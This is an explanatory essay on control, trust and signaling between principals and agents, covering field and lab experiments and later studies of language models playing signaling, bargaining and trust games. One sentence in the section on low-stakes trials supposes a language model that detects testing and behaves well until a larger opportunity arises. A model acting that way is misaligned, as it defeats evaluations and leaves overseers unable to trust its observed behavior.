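Friebel and Schnedler cite two field studies of teams. Kirkman and Rosen surveyed more than 100 teams in four firms and found that those with more autonomy performed better. Gerwin and Moffat studied 53 engineering teams in 14 firms and found that teams did worse and became less cohesive when managers withdrew their autonomy, for instance by introducing monitoring. Both findings fit the model, but neither shows that a signal caused the difference, since managers may have allowed better teams more autonomy.

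The most direct evidence on contracts comes from American consultants. D'Acunto, Xie and Yao (2022), in *Trust and contracts*, used a shock that lowered trust between companies and consultants at different times in different places. After trust fell, contracts became more complex and covered more contingencies that a court could verify. The most common additions were clauses on non-competition, confidentiality, indemnification and termination. New standard templates did not explain the change. An earlier version, *Trust and Contracts* (2020), reports no such effect where the consultants were also shareholders.

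This is good evidence that distrust leads to more complete contracts, which Herold's model also implies. But it does not show that anyone wrote or omitted a clause because of what it would reveal. D'Acunto and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that people who do not trust each other to react well to unplanned events will pay more to settle things in advance. That would happen even if consultants drew no conclusions from the contract. Their explanation also accounts for the result for shareholders, who lose money if they harm the company.

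A missing clause need not be a display of trust either, since *Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (2014) describes conditions under which principals may omit terms that would cost nothing to verify. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2026) also argue that strong enforcement and trust can be complements rather than substitutes. To find signaling in the consulting contracts, one would have to look at the work that the contracts don't cover. If consultants did that work less well when a client with private reasons for her opinion of them chose to add a clause, but not when a law or her insurer required the same clause, they would probably have inferred something about her opinion from her choice.

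## Do rules that apply to everyone avoid the problem?

A bank may require two signatures on every large payment, whoever makes it. Clerks have little reason to feel insulted, because the bank would want the second signature even if it thought they were all honest. An agent learns nothing about his own principal's beliefs from a restriction that every type of principal would impose or that none can avoid.

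Rules that apply to everyone arise in different ways, and an agent can still infer something from most of them:

| How the rule arises | Example | What an agent may still infer |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires it | Background checks on all teachers | What lawmakers think of people in his job |
| The principal sets it before she knows who the agent will be | A spending limit that comes with a post | What she thinks of people in general |
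| The principal chooses it for all her current staff | Monitoring software on every computer | What she thinks of her staff as a group |
| The principal has another threat in mind | Bag searches meant to catch thieves among visitors | Very little, if the other threat is real |

### When the law decides

The experiments in which the principal did not choose whether to impose control suggest that a legal requirement would do little harm to voluntary effort. In the experiment by Burdin and colleagues, for instance, hardly any agents gave less with a minimum than without one when a third party decided whether to impose it.

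But a legal requirement also prevents an optimistic principal from showing trust. Whether this hurts her depends on what agents believed beforehand, as Sliwka's example with 10% conformists shows. Suppose a law imposes the minimum of 10 points on everyone and agents learn nothing from it. Conformists then act on their initial beliefs, and the principal earns the following average income per agent.

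| | Principals choose | Law, if agents expect most people to be fair | Law, if agents expect most people to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 65.6 | 69.2 | 63.2 |
| Pessimist | 36.2 | 42.2 | 36.2 |

If agents start with a good opinion of other people, both types of principal gain from the law. The optimist no longer has to give up the minimum to show trust, and the pessimist no longer reveals her doubts by imposing it. If agents start with a poor opinion, the optimist loses 2.4 points because she can no longer correct it. The law may also change that opinion if people take it as a sign that cheating is common.

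A rule that applies to everyone avoids the problem only if the agent knows that the principal had no choice. A worker who has never heard of the law requiring a restriction may blame his employer for it. An employer can still reveal her doubts by adding controls that the law does not require, or by enforcing a rule that most other employers ignore.

### Rules set in advance

A principal who sets a rule before she knows who the agent will be cannot be expressing an opinion of him. Aimone and Butera (2016), in *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, tested whether control does less harm when it is set this way. In their game, a principal could limit how far an agent returned an investor's generosity, and the principal and the agent had the same financial interest. A similar case would be a firm that limits the refunds its sales staff may grant, when refunds reduce both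 its profit and their commission.

Control had hidden costs even though the principal and the agent shared an interest. These costs were smaller when the principal restricted all agents in advance than when she restricted one agent directly. Yet principals were less likely to impose a restriction when it had to apply to every agent, possibly because it would also bind agents they would rather leave free.

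Setting a rule before people know their roles may not be enough if it still binds only one side. In *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, a later paper on their experiment with agreements, Kessler and Leider (2014) estimated how much the same agent's effort changed when his partner wanted a minimum. When a player could restrict only her partner, effort fell by 1.8 points if she decided after learning their roles and by 5.0 points if she decided before. The difference was not significant, so there was no sign that deciding early helped.

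Effort rose by 0.2 points when the minimum would bind whichever player became the agent, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 2 points. There is still a good reason why a mutual rule might cause less offense. Suppose the minimum is 10, each player has an even chance of becoming the agent, and nobody reacts to the rule itself. A selfish player who thinks 70% of people are selfish expects to gain 7 points from the rule as a possible principal and lose 5 as a possible agent, for a net gain of 2. A generous player who thinks 40% are selfish expects to gain 4 and lose nothing, since she would have given more than 10 anyway.

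The generous player now has more to gain from the rule than the selfish one, so an agent has less reason to take the rule as a sign of selfishness. Kessler and Leider make this point about Ellingsen and Johannesson's esteem model, where control does harm because it suggests the principal is selfish. By the same reasoning, a manager who requires her staff to log their hours reveals less about her character if she must also log her own.

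### Rules for all current staff

An employer who already knows her staff may impose a rule on all of them because of what she knows about a few. Each worker then learns less about her opinion of him than if she had singled him out. Suppose she has a private report on each worker, equally likely to be good or bad, and restricts everyone if more than half of the reports are bad. A restricted worker should put the following probability on his own report being bad.

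| Workers under the rule | Chance that a given worker's report is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 64% |
| 101 | 54% |

A general rule solves the problem only for a worker who cares about his employer's opinion of him in particular. In a large company, a worker learns almost nothing from the rule about what his employer thinks of him personally, but he still learns that most of the reports were bad, which is what matters to him if he is one of Sliwka's conformists.

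In De Chiara and colleagues' experiment with a chief executive and supervisors, workers gave somewhat more under the chief executive's general rule than under their own supervisor's, which fits this partial benefit. The two restrictions reduced the share of workers who gave more than the minimum by the same amount. Among those who still gave more, the supervisor's restriction lowered gifts by about 5 points, while the chief executive's lowered them by about 2, which was not significant. The general rule therefore seems to have softened the reaction of workers who were only mildly put off, but not of those who responded to any control by doing the least they could. De Chiara and colleagues also cite Hagemann's finding that control becomes more beneficial as the team under it grows.

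Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, report a field experiment with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Introducing control into an existing work relationship significantly reduced performance. Performance fell mainly on challenging tasks and mainly among workers who cared about more than the pay, and it did not change on simple tasks. The experiment shows that control can do harm in real work, but not whether a general rule does less harm than a targeted one. Timing may also matter, because workers may see a rule they have always had as part of the job but wonder why a new one was introduced partway through.

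### Rules aimed at another threat

Schnedler and Vadovic tested what happens when the principal has a reason to impose a minimum that has nothing to do with the agent. In their baseline treatment, she always faced a human agent. In another, a computer replaced him half the time and always gave the least allowed, which was 0 points without the minimum and 10 with it. The principal decided whether to impose the minimum without knowing whether she faced the human or the computer. A human agent who was replaced kept his 120 points.

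Let p be the chance that she faces the human, and let x_free and x_control be what she expects him to give without and with the minimum. Her expected payoff is

- 2 × [p × x_free + (1 − p) × 0] if she leaves the agent free
- 2 × [p × x_control + (1 − p) × 10] if she imposes the minimum

Leaving the agent free is therefore at least as good for her only if

x_free − x_control ≥ [(1 − p) / p] × 10

If the principal is certain to face the human, she does better to leave him free if control would lower his effort at all. If she faces the computer half the time, leaving him free is worthwhile only if control would lower his effort by at least 10 points. If she faces the computer three quarters of the time, the drop must be at least 30 points.

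The other threat can therefore hide what the principal believes. In the earlier example, where voluntary givers gave 30 when free and 15 under the minimum, an optimist expected control to lower average effort by 5 points, from 18 to 13. She would leave the agent free only if p were at least two thirds. If the computer has more than a one-third chance of taking his place, optimists and pessimists both impose the minimum. An agent who understands this has no reason to think worse of a principal who imposes it. If he therefore gives as much as before, she has even more reason to impose it.

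In another treatment, the minimum protected the principal's property. She began with 20 points and the agent with 110. He could give her up to 110 points or take up to 10 from her, and she could forbid him to take any. For each point he took, she lost 2 and he gained 1. This changed only the description of the game, since the possible final payoffs were the same as in the baseline treatment.

| | Baseline | Possible computer | Principal's property |
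|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who gave less under control | 37% | 9% | 11% |
| Effect of agents' reactions on the principal's payoff | −6.88 | −2.06 | +6.11 |
| Principals who controlled | 23 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 32 of 36 |

The hidden cost was significantly smaller in both new treatments. The positive figure for the property treatment comes from one agent, who gave the maximum under control and nothing without it. If he is left out, the effect is close to zero and still significantly different from the baseline. However, the groups were small. The share of agents who gave less under control fell from 37% to 9%, which is a fall from about 12 agents to about 3.

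Schnedler and Vadovic had predicted these results by combining their guilt model with a conjecture about legitimacy. They call control legitimate if the agent thinks the principal expects at least as much from him with control as without it. They conjectured that agents are more likely to see control as legitimate if it is not aimed only at them or if it protects the principal's property. The prediction depends on this conjecture because, in the guilt model alone, a principal who faces the computer half the time could impose the minimum even if the human then gives up to 10 points less, so the hidden cost could be larger than in the baseline.

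Signaling could also explain the result with the computer. All 33 agents in that treatment expected the principal to impose the minimum, compared with 28 of 32 in the baseline, and people learn little from something they were sure would happen. But by the same logic, a principal who left the agent free despite the computer would have shown remarkable trust. Agents also had to state what they would give in that case, and few rewarded the principal for it. They seem to have excused control without considering how much trust a principal would have shown by leaving them free.

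The property treatment is harder to explain by signaling alone, because the principal had the same information and payoffs as in the baseline. Perhaps people see a ban on taking as a normal precaution, like a lock that even a trusting owner would put on a storeroom. Consistent with this, 89% of principals imposed the ban, compared with 70% who imposed the minimum in the baseline.

### Accepting a rule because it is fair

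People may also accept a general rule because they think it is fair, whatever it reveals about the principal's beliefs. Kessler and Leider explain their results this way, drawing on research on procedural fairness, the idea that people judge a decision by how it was made as well as by its outcome. Gerald Leventhal's principles from 1980 include treating people consistently and keeping one's own interests out of the decision. Other researchers stress giving those affected a say. In an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, participants who could vote on a tax system became more productive over time than those who had one imposed on them.

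Rules that seem fair are often also the ones that don't signal distrust, but not always. A law that requires monitoring of junior staff but not of managers may seem unfair, yet it reveals nothing about a particular employer's opinion. If an employer consults her staff and then monitors everyone, including herself, because she has seen evidence of widespread cheating, the procedure may be fair, but the monitoring still signals that she thinks cheating is common. Impartiality could explain why the agents in the experiment by Burdin and colleagues so readily accepted a minimum set by a third party, who had nothing to gain. Consistency can't explain it, since the minimum bound only the agents, and neither can having a say in the decision.

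### Exemptions and the cost of uniformity

When a principal exempts some people from a general rule, the others can learn something about whether the principal trusts them. Suppose a company monitors 100 workers and privately trusts half of them. If it exempts 5 of the trusted workers, 45 trusted and 50 distrusted workers remain monitored. A monitored worker who knows this should raise his estimate of the chance that the company distrusts him from 50% to 53%. If it exempts 40 trusted workers instead, 10 trusted and 50 distrusted workers remain, and his estimate should rise to 83%. Exempting workers by lottery would avoid this.

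The reason for an exemption matters too. *Clarity Matters When Monitoring Remote Workers* describes an experiment by MIT researchers with several hundred people hired through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. In one group, the researchers stopped monitoring productive workers, kept monitoring less productive ones, and told both why. In another group, productive workers could opt out of monitoring, but the researchers did not link this to their productivity. Unless an employer explains which of a worker's qualities she doubts, he may wonder whether she doubts his honesty when she only thinks he is slow.

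A rule can also apply to everyone but be used selectively. Schnedler and Vadovic quote the code of conduct of the telephone company Verizon, in which the company reserves the right to monitor employees' communications to protect staff and company assets. This power covers all employees, so its existence singles nobody out. But an employee who learns that the company has read his e-mail and nobody else's has good reason to think it suspects him.

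Treating everyone alike also means controlling people who do not need it. Suppose 40% of agents are selfish and give 0 when free and 10 under the minimum, while the other 60% give 30 either way because they do not resent a general rule. If the principal can tell them apart, she gains 20 points from each selfish agent she restricts. A general rule gains her the same total, an average of only 8 points per agent. If control costs 5 points per agent, the general rule is still worthwhile, but restricting only the selfish agents is better. If it costs 12, restricting the selfish agents still pays, but a principal who insists on treating everyone alike does best to control nobody.

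## What does good behavior under tight control show about an agent?

A principal who wants to restrict only the agents who need it must first identify them. Economists call this screening, and she does it by putting agents in a situation where different types behave differently. Tight control hinders screening because it makes trustworthy and untrustworthy agents act alike.

Suppose a shop owner thinks it 50% likely that her new cashier is trustworthy. If she stands beside him all day, a trustworthy cashier's takings are correct on 98% of days and an untrustworthy one's on 95%. One correct day then raises her estimate only to

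0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) = 50.8%

If she leaves him alone, the takings are correct on 90% of days with a trustworthy cashier and 30% with an untrustworthy one. When she goes through the accounts later, one correct day raises her estimate to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 75%

She would need 36 correct days in a row to learn as much while standing beside him, and even a trustworthy cashier has only a 48% chance of managing that. Leaving him alone gives her better evidence, but given her initial estimate, the takings will be wrong on 40% of those days, compared with 3.5% of the days when she stands beside him. She also learns nothing from leaving him alone unless she checks the accounts at some point.

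A principal can learn more about an agent when control covers only part of what the agent does. In the earlier example of the minimum-requirement game, a principal who imposed the minimum could still tell selfish agents from voluntary givers, because the selfish agents gave exactly 10 points and the voluntary givers gave 15.

### How often to check a new employee

An employer can usually dismiss a new worker easily during probation but not afterwards, so she wants to identify unreliable workers early. In *How often should you open the door?* (working paper 2003, article 2008), Ichino and Muehlheusser show that she should not check on everyone during probation, even if checking is free.

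In their model, reliable workers do not mind effort, while unreliable ones do. The employer announces the chance q that she will check on each worker during probation, and a check always reveals shirking. She dismisses anyone she catches. Everyone else gets a permanent job, in which unreliable workers shirk because she can no longer dismiss them.

Suppose the permanent job is worth 2 to a worker, and shirking during probation is worth c to an unreliable worker, where c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If he shirks, he loses the job with probability q, so he shirks if c is greater than 2q. If half of all new workers are reliable, the results are as follows.

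| Chance of a check (q) | Unreliable workers who shirk | Unreliable workers she catches | Chance that a worker who passes a check is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | no checks |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 83% |
| 25% | 50% | **12.5%** | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 56% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More frequent checks make her more likely to catch a worker who shirks, but they also lead fewer workers to shirk. She does best with a checking rate of 25%. At 50% or above, every unreliable worker imitates a reliable one, so she ends up with the same workforce she would have had with no checks. Ichino and Muehlheusser prove that the best rate always lies between zero and the point where nobody shirks, whether or not all costs of effort are equally likely.

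An unreliable worker can imitate a reliable one without knowing when a check will come. At a check rate of 25%, a worker with c = 0.4 would save 0.4 by shirking but lose 0.5 on average, so he works hard until the job is permanent and then shirks.

Unreliable workers most often imitate reliable ones when the job is most desirable. If the permanent job were worth 10, a 10% chance of a check would be enough to make everyone behave. The best rate of checking, 5%, would catch only 2.5% of unreliable workers. Ichino and Muehlheusser conclude that probation is then close to useless for detecting them.

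The employer must also be able to commit to checking rarely. Once workers have chosen their effort, she would like to check on all of them, since checks are free. If workers expect this, none of them shirks and she learns nothing.

Ichino and Muehlheusser cite evidence that both types of worker exist. In a large Italian bank, 42% of new employees were never absent, during or after probation. Among the others, absences rose on average when probation ended. The model also predicts that relationships that begin with heavy monitoring will go worse later, but in their 2003 paper they leave this for future research.

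### What supervisors conclude

Supervisors do not always draw the right conclusion from good behavior. Pfeffer's *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance* describes a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland in which participants supervised two workers who were really the experimenter's assistants. Chance decided which one they had to watch more closely. When participants could choose whom to watch on a second task, they chose the same worker again, assuming that he was less trustworthy. In 1970, Arie Kruglanski also found that supervisors distrusted the worker they had watched more.

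The two workers in Strickland's experiment had done similar work, so it was reasonable to trust the less closely watched one more. In the shop example, the same good day supports an estimate of 75% under looser control and 50.8% under tighter control. But in the experiment, chance had decided whom to watch, so the extra supervision was no evidence against the more closely watched worker. A supervisor had no reason to think worse of him than she did at the start, and by watching him closely again she lost the opportunity to learn more about him.

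Contracts can have a similar effect. *Doing Away with Lawyers*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002) in which one player could keep $8 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the $8 became $24, which the partner could split equally or divide $20 to $4 in his own favor. Some players heard that their partner had accepted a binding contract for two rounds and then rejected it in the third. All of these players passed the money under the contract, but only about 40% did so without it. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

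Malhotra and Murnighan argue that players credited the contract for their partners' good behavior. This can explain why trust did not build during the first two rounds, but it cannot easily explain why trust fell to less than half the level that strangers showed without any contract. Good behavior that proves nothing should leave a player's opinion of the partner unchanged. Players probably took the partner's refusal to renew the contract as a bad sign in itself.

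Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) reports an experiment with 80 pairs of American students. In each of many rounds, a principal could send points to an agent. The points quadrupled on the way, and the agent decided how many to return. In half of the treatments, both players knew before each round whether the principal would observe the agent's choice. Agents returned more than the principal had sent in 88% of observed rounds and 35% of unobserved rounds. Yet principals sent points in 83% of unobserved rounds, not significantly less often than in observed rounds (94%).

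In a second experiment, with students in Singapore, the agent received $18 if the principal sent him $6, and could either split the $18 equally or keep it all. Some principals also earned money for predicting his choice. Their predictions were wrong in 45% of unobserved rounds, and 83% of those errors were too optimistic. Each time a principal saw her agent behave well, she became about 4 percentage points more likely to trust him in a later unobserved round. On average, principals lost more than half of what they sent in unobserved rounds.

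Even seeing how other agents behaved did little to make principals more willing to send money unobserved. In a third experiment, some principals could follow every decision in several other pairs, including what agents did in unobserved rounds. They sent money in 49% of their own unobserved rounds, compared with 47% for principals without this information.

Strickland's participants seem to have given too little credit for good behavior under observation, while participants in the study by Schweitzer and colleagues seem to have given too much. Strickland's participants compared two workers, which may have drawn their attention to the difference in supervision. In the other study, each principal had only one agent and no one to compare him with.

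### How control can make itself necessary

The shop owner can get stuck supervising a cashier who doesn't need it. Suppose that standing beside him costs her 5 a day in lost time, and a day with wrong takings costs her 20. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he doesn't need supervision, she expects to lose 5.7 a day with supervision and 8 without, so she supervises. She would stop if her estimate rose above about 70%, but that would take 28 correct days in a row under supervision. If supervision made both types of cashier behave exactly alike, her estimate would never rise.

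One day without supervision would cost her an extra 2.3 on average. There is a 60% chance that the takings would be correct. If they were, her estimate would rise to 75%, and she would then save an average of 0.55 a day by leaving him alone. The trial is therefore worthwhile if he will stay for at least seven more days, but an owner who considers only today's losses will never try it.

If supervision also makes the cashier care less about the shop, as models of the hidden costs of control suggest, his behavior may seem to confirm her doubts.

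Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found a similar loop among people who were themselves subject to control. They told 124 students in Leiden that they were in groups of four, with 10 chips each. A group earned a bonus if its members contributed at least 30 chips in total. Some students faced a fine for each chip they kept, but the experimenters also made those chips more valuable, so the financial incentive stayed the same.

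Students without a fine were reluctant to introduce one unless they heard their group had failed. Students who already had a fine wanted to keep it, whether they heard their group had succeeded or failed. They were also more pessimistic about succeeding without it. They apparently took success as evidence that the fine worked and failure as evidence that they needed it.

Removing a sanction can reveal that it damaged trust. *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Daele and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments in which people who had experienced a sanction trusted other members of their group less than people who had not. They also cooperated less, but only when trust had been high to begin with.

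Later evidence on cooperation is mixed. Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) had 200 students in Japan play ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, each student divided 20 points between themselves and a common pool. In half of the groups, anyone who gave too little in the first five rounds lost 12 points. Average contributions in these groups fell from 14.1 to 7.7 points when the penalty ended. But groups that had never had a penalty gave only 5.7 points in the same rounds, and the difference between the two kinds of group was not significant. The penalty did no visible lasting harm, although groups that gave so little without a penalty may not have had much trust to lose.

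The reason people are given for ending control can also matter. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,823 participants in which a sanction was lifted after one round. Participants who were told it was lifted because the experimenters trusted most people to contribute enough gave about 25% more on average than those who were given no reason. Telling participants that the experimenters did not trust most people had about the same effect as giving no reason, so people seem to expect others to contribute little when a sanction ends without explanation.

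### When it is better to learn less

Sometimes a principal should keep control even if relaxing it would show her whether the agent is trustworthy. In the shop example, even a trustworthy cashier makes mistakes on 10% of days when he is alone, compared with 2% when the owner supervises him. If a mistake costs more than 62.5, preventing those extra mistakes is worth more than the 5 a day that supervision costs. The owner would then supervise even a cashier she knew she could trust, so learning about his character would not change what she does.

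Ichino and Muehlheusser also acknowledge that an employer should check more often if work during probation matters. In the example where the permanent job is worth 2, the best rate of checking rises from 25% to 37.5% if she loses 0.5 for each worker who shirks during probation. If she loses 1 or more for each, she does best to check often enough that nobody shirks, even though she then learns nothing about the workers. But if she cannot keep checking that often after probation, she will still employ all the unreliable workers, and they can start shirking.

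Trials with low stakes let a principal learn about an agent while risking less. The owner could leave the cashier alone with the petty cash before trusting him with the day's takings. This can expose a careless or impatient agent, but one who is waiting for a larger opportunity has every reason to pass. The same is true of a language model that can detect that it is being tested. The trial is therefore least informative about the agents who could do the most damage later.

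Random checks make it harder for an agent to behave well only when the principal is watching. In the other half of their first experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues did not tell agents which rounds the principal would see. With a 40% chance of observation, agents returned more than they had been sent in 71% of rounds, compared with 61% when they knew in advance which rounds she would see. The rounds she saw were also a fair sample of her agent's behavior, but only of his behavior when he knew she might be watching. Cooperation was higher when the chance of observation was 80%. To learn how he would behave if he felt sure nobody would check, she would have to convince him of that and then check anyway.

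## How do language models play signaling and screening games?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a large body of writing. Researchers test one in an economic game by describing the rules in its instructions and asking for its move. The model can play principal or agent, and it can start each game with no memory of the last. These experiments are relevant to control because they can show whether a model infers anything from a principal's choice and whether it gives effort it is free to withhold.

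### A sender who can say anything

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel modeled this case in 1982. A sender sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks an action between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to exceed the number by a fixed bias, say 0.12. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and the one they wanted.

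Precise honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the receiver believed every message, a sender who saw 0.50 would say 0.62. But the receiver can believe a vague message. Suppose the sender says only "low" for numbers below 0.26 and "high" for the rest. The receiver then picks the middle of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender who saw exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between the two, so he is indifferent. Senders with lower numbers prefer to say "low" and those with higher numbers prefer "high", so nobody gains by lying.

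This bias allows at most two messages. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.48, so three intervals would need a total length of more than 1.44. A smaller bias allows more intervals.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the sender and collected 39,569 messages. They measured how much the messages revealed about the number on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The figures for models exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format.

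| Bias | Most intervals in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically reported the number plus their bias, so a model given 0.50 reported about 0.62. The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages, which in effect subtracted the bias, whereas a receiver who took the messages literally would have been fooled. Against the fitted receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses 0.014 by revealing everything and an average of 0.050 by playing the equilibrium. Openness therefore benefited the models, and it does not show that they would be honest where vagueness served them better. Cai and Wang (2006) found that people also reveal more than they would in equilibrium.

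Instructions to maximize the payoff or to be honest made almost no difference, but a hint about the number of intervals mattered. When the hint gave the right number, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages. The other four models almost never did. When the hint gave too high a number, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true intervals, in 9% to 35% of messages. The others may have been fitting intervals to whatever number they were given.

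### Do different types separate?

Liang and Xu (2026) tested separation in a bargaining game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and the total price. Each unit costs the seller 30 and retails for 60. The buyer privately knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller thinks both are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns making offers, and each side's profit is worth less the longer they take to agree.

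If the buyer makes the first offer, in equilibrium that offer reveals the buyer's type and the two sides agree at once. If the seller goes first, the opening offer screens buyers, because those with high demand accept it and those with low demand reject it and make a counteroffer in the second round. In 2,160 negotiations, nine models each bargained with a copy of themselves.

| Buyer's demand | Rounds to agreement in equilibrium | Rounds to agreement among models |
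|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| Low | 1.51 | 3.08 |

The seller could therefore learn very little about the buyer from delay, but the final contracts were more informative. A buyer with high demand who ordered only 40 units would realize about 56% of the possible gains from trade, and a buyer with low demand who ordered 80 would realize almost none. The strongest models realized 98.9% on average, so the two types must have separated by ending up with very different orders. This took about three rounds, and at the game's discount rates the delay substantially reduced their payoffs. People in comparable experiments by Davis and Hyndman also usually reached agreement, with little delay.

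The least capable third of the models, which included the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the most capable third (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tests part of the same reasoning with a bluffing game. A player with a secret value from 1 to 6 claims that it is at least some number, and an opponent can challenge the claim. The opponent gains 4 by challenging a bluff and loses 2 by challenging a true claim, so a challenge is worthwhile if the chance of a bluff is above one third. In equilibrium, players bluff often enough to make that chance exactly one third. Actual play varied between models.

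*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that, in markets where only the expert knows what the customer needs, language models playing customers kept approaching experts even when they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. This matters for adverse selection because, in theory, customers who do badly leave, and their leaving disciplines the experts.

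In persuasion games, the sender commits beforehand to a rule about what to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' disclosures came closer to the theory, and that the receiving model's initial beliefs strongly affected the outcome. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five models with theory in 62 settings, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, matched it well enough to pass.

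These studies cover senders more than receivers. Few measure how far a model's belief after seeing a choice is from the belief Bayes' rule implies, and that gap matters most for control. There also seem to be no published experiments in which language models play Spence's job-market game or Cho and Kreps's "beer-quiche" game, where a weak player can pass for a strong one by his choice of breakfast. Research on job markets has studied models as tools. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) suggests that freelancers' written proposals used to signal effort and stopped doing so once language models could write them. In signaling theory's terms, the sorting condition failed because good proposals became easy for everyone to produce.

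### Contracts and voluntary effort

Models acting for firms can be much less trusting than people. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product to one buyer. The change raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the adapted version. Once the seller has spent the money, a selfish buyer can offer almost nothing. An option to buy at $15,000 solves the problem, because the buyer will use it only if the seller has adapted the product. In theory, it fails if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make a lower offer.

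The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The figures for people come from a 2011 experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

| Contract | Should the seller adapt? | People who did | Models that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000 | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Same option, but the buyer may make a new offer | No | 67.2% | 0% |

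Yao and colleagues had told the models to maximize profit. When they removed that instruction and reran the games with no contract and with the two options, the models invested exactly as before. The sellers were right to be wary, since model buyers offered at most $1,000 for an adapted product worth $22,000.

This game involves no private information about types, but it matters for the hidden cost of control because an agent that gives nothing voluntarily has no voluntary contribution to withdraw in response to control. Each model was spending a company's money as its sales or procurement agent, and a conscientious human employee might also refuse to give that money away, so the result doesn't establish that these models lack generosity.

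Language models seem to prefer control when they act as principals. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kirshner, Pan and Wu in which model principals chose enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often chose bonuses that depend on trust. The tendency was stronger in reasoning models. If a model would choose the enforceable contract whatever it believed about the agent, the agent could not infer those beliefs from its choice.

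Some models do give effort against their own payoff. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let a model either do a task of its own, worth 0.35, or pay a cost k to uncover a hazard that threatened its partner. Uncovering the hazard earned the team a reward of 1, of which the model received a share α. Helping therefore paid if

α > 0.35 + k

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the model needed more than 45% of the reward to gain from helping. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never helping when its share was just below the threshold and always helping when it was just above. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of them, but in only 14.8% of those just below the threshold, so it must have helped more often when the sacrifice was larger. All three models had correctly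 answered questions about the payoffs, and some of the explanations given with unprofitable help prioritized protecting the partner.

Fable 5's generosity depended on the setting. In the full game, where its partners were other models rather than scripts, it uncovered the hazard 55.6% of the time when doing so was free and 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15.

### Do models return more when trusted?

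In the standard trust game, one player sends money to another, the amount is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. Senders give about half of what they have, and recipients return about 37% of what they have available. A recipient who gets more can return more without responding to trust, so the share returned is a better measure of that response than the amount.

Language models return money. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that they exchanged amounts well above zero in a single round, even when told to be selfish, but repaid trust differently from people over repeated rounds. It is less clear why they return money.

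Language models may base their behavior on what they infer about others. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how trustworthy 20 models expect others to be. For GPT-4.1, the estimate helped predict how much the model itself reciprocated. Sliwka's conformists would show the same pattern, because they act as they believe others do. The false consensus effect could also produce it, since a model might assume that others behave as it does.

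Training can also produce cooperation without changing beliefs. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models trained on prosocial and antisocial behavior as senders in the trust game. After ten exchanges in which a partner described as a user of AI assistants had repaid them well, the prosocial models sent about $8.6 and the antisocial ones about $3.7. Both expected to get about $15 back, so their expectations can't explain the gap. Good repayment records still raised transfers by both kinds of model. The result shows that a model's generosity can be a poor guide to its beliefs, though returning money may work differently from sending it.

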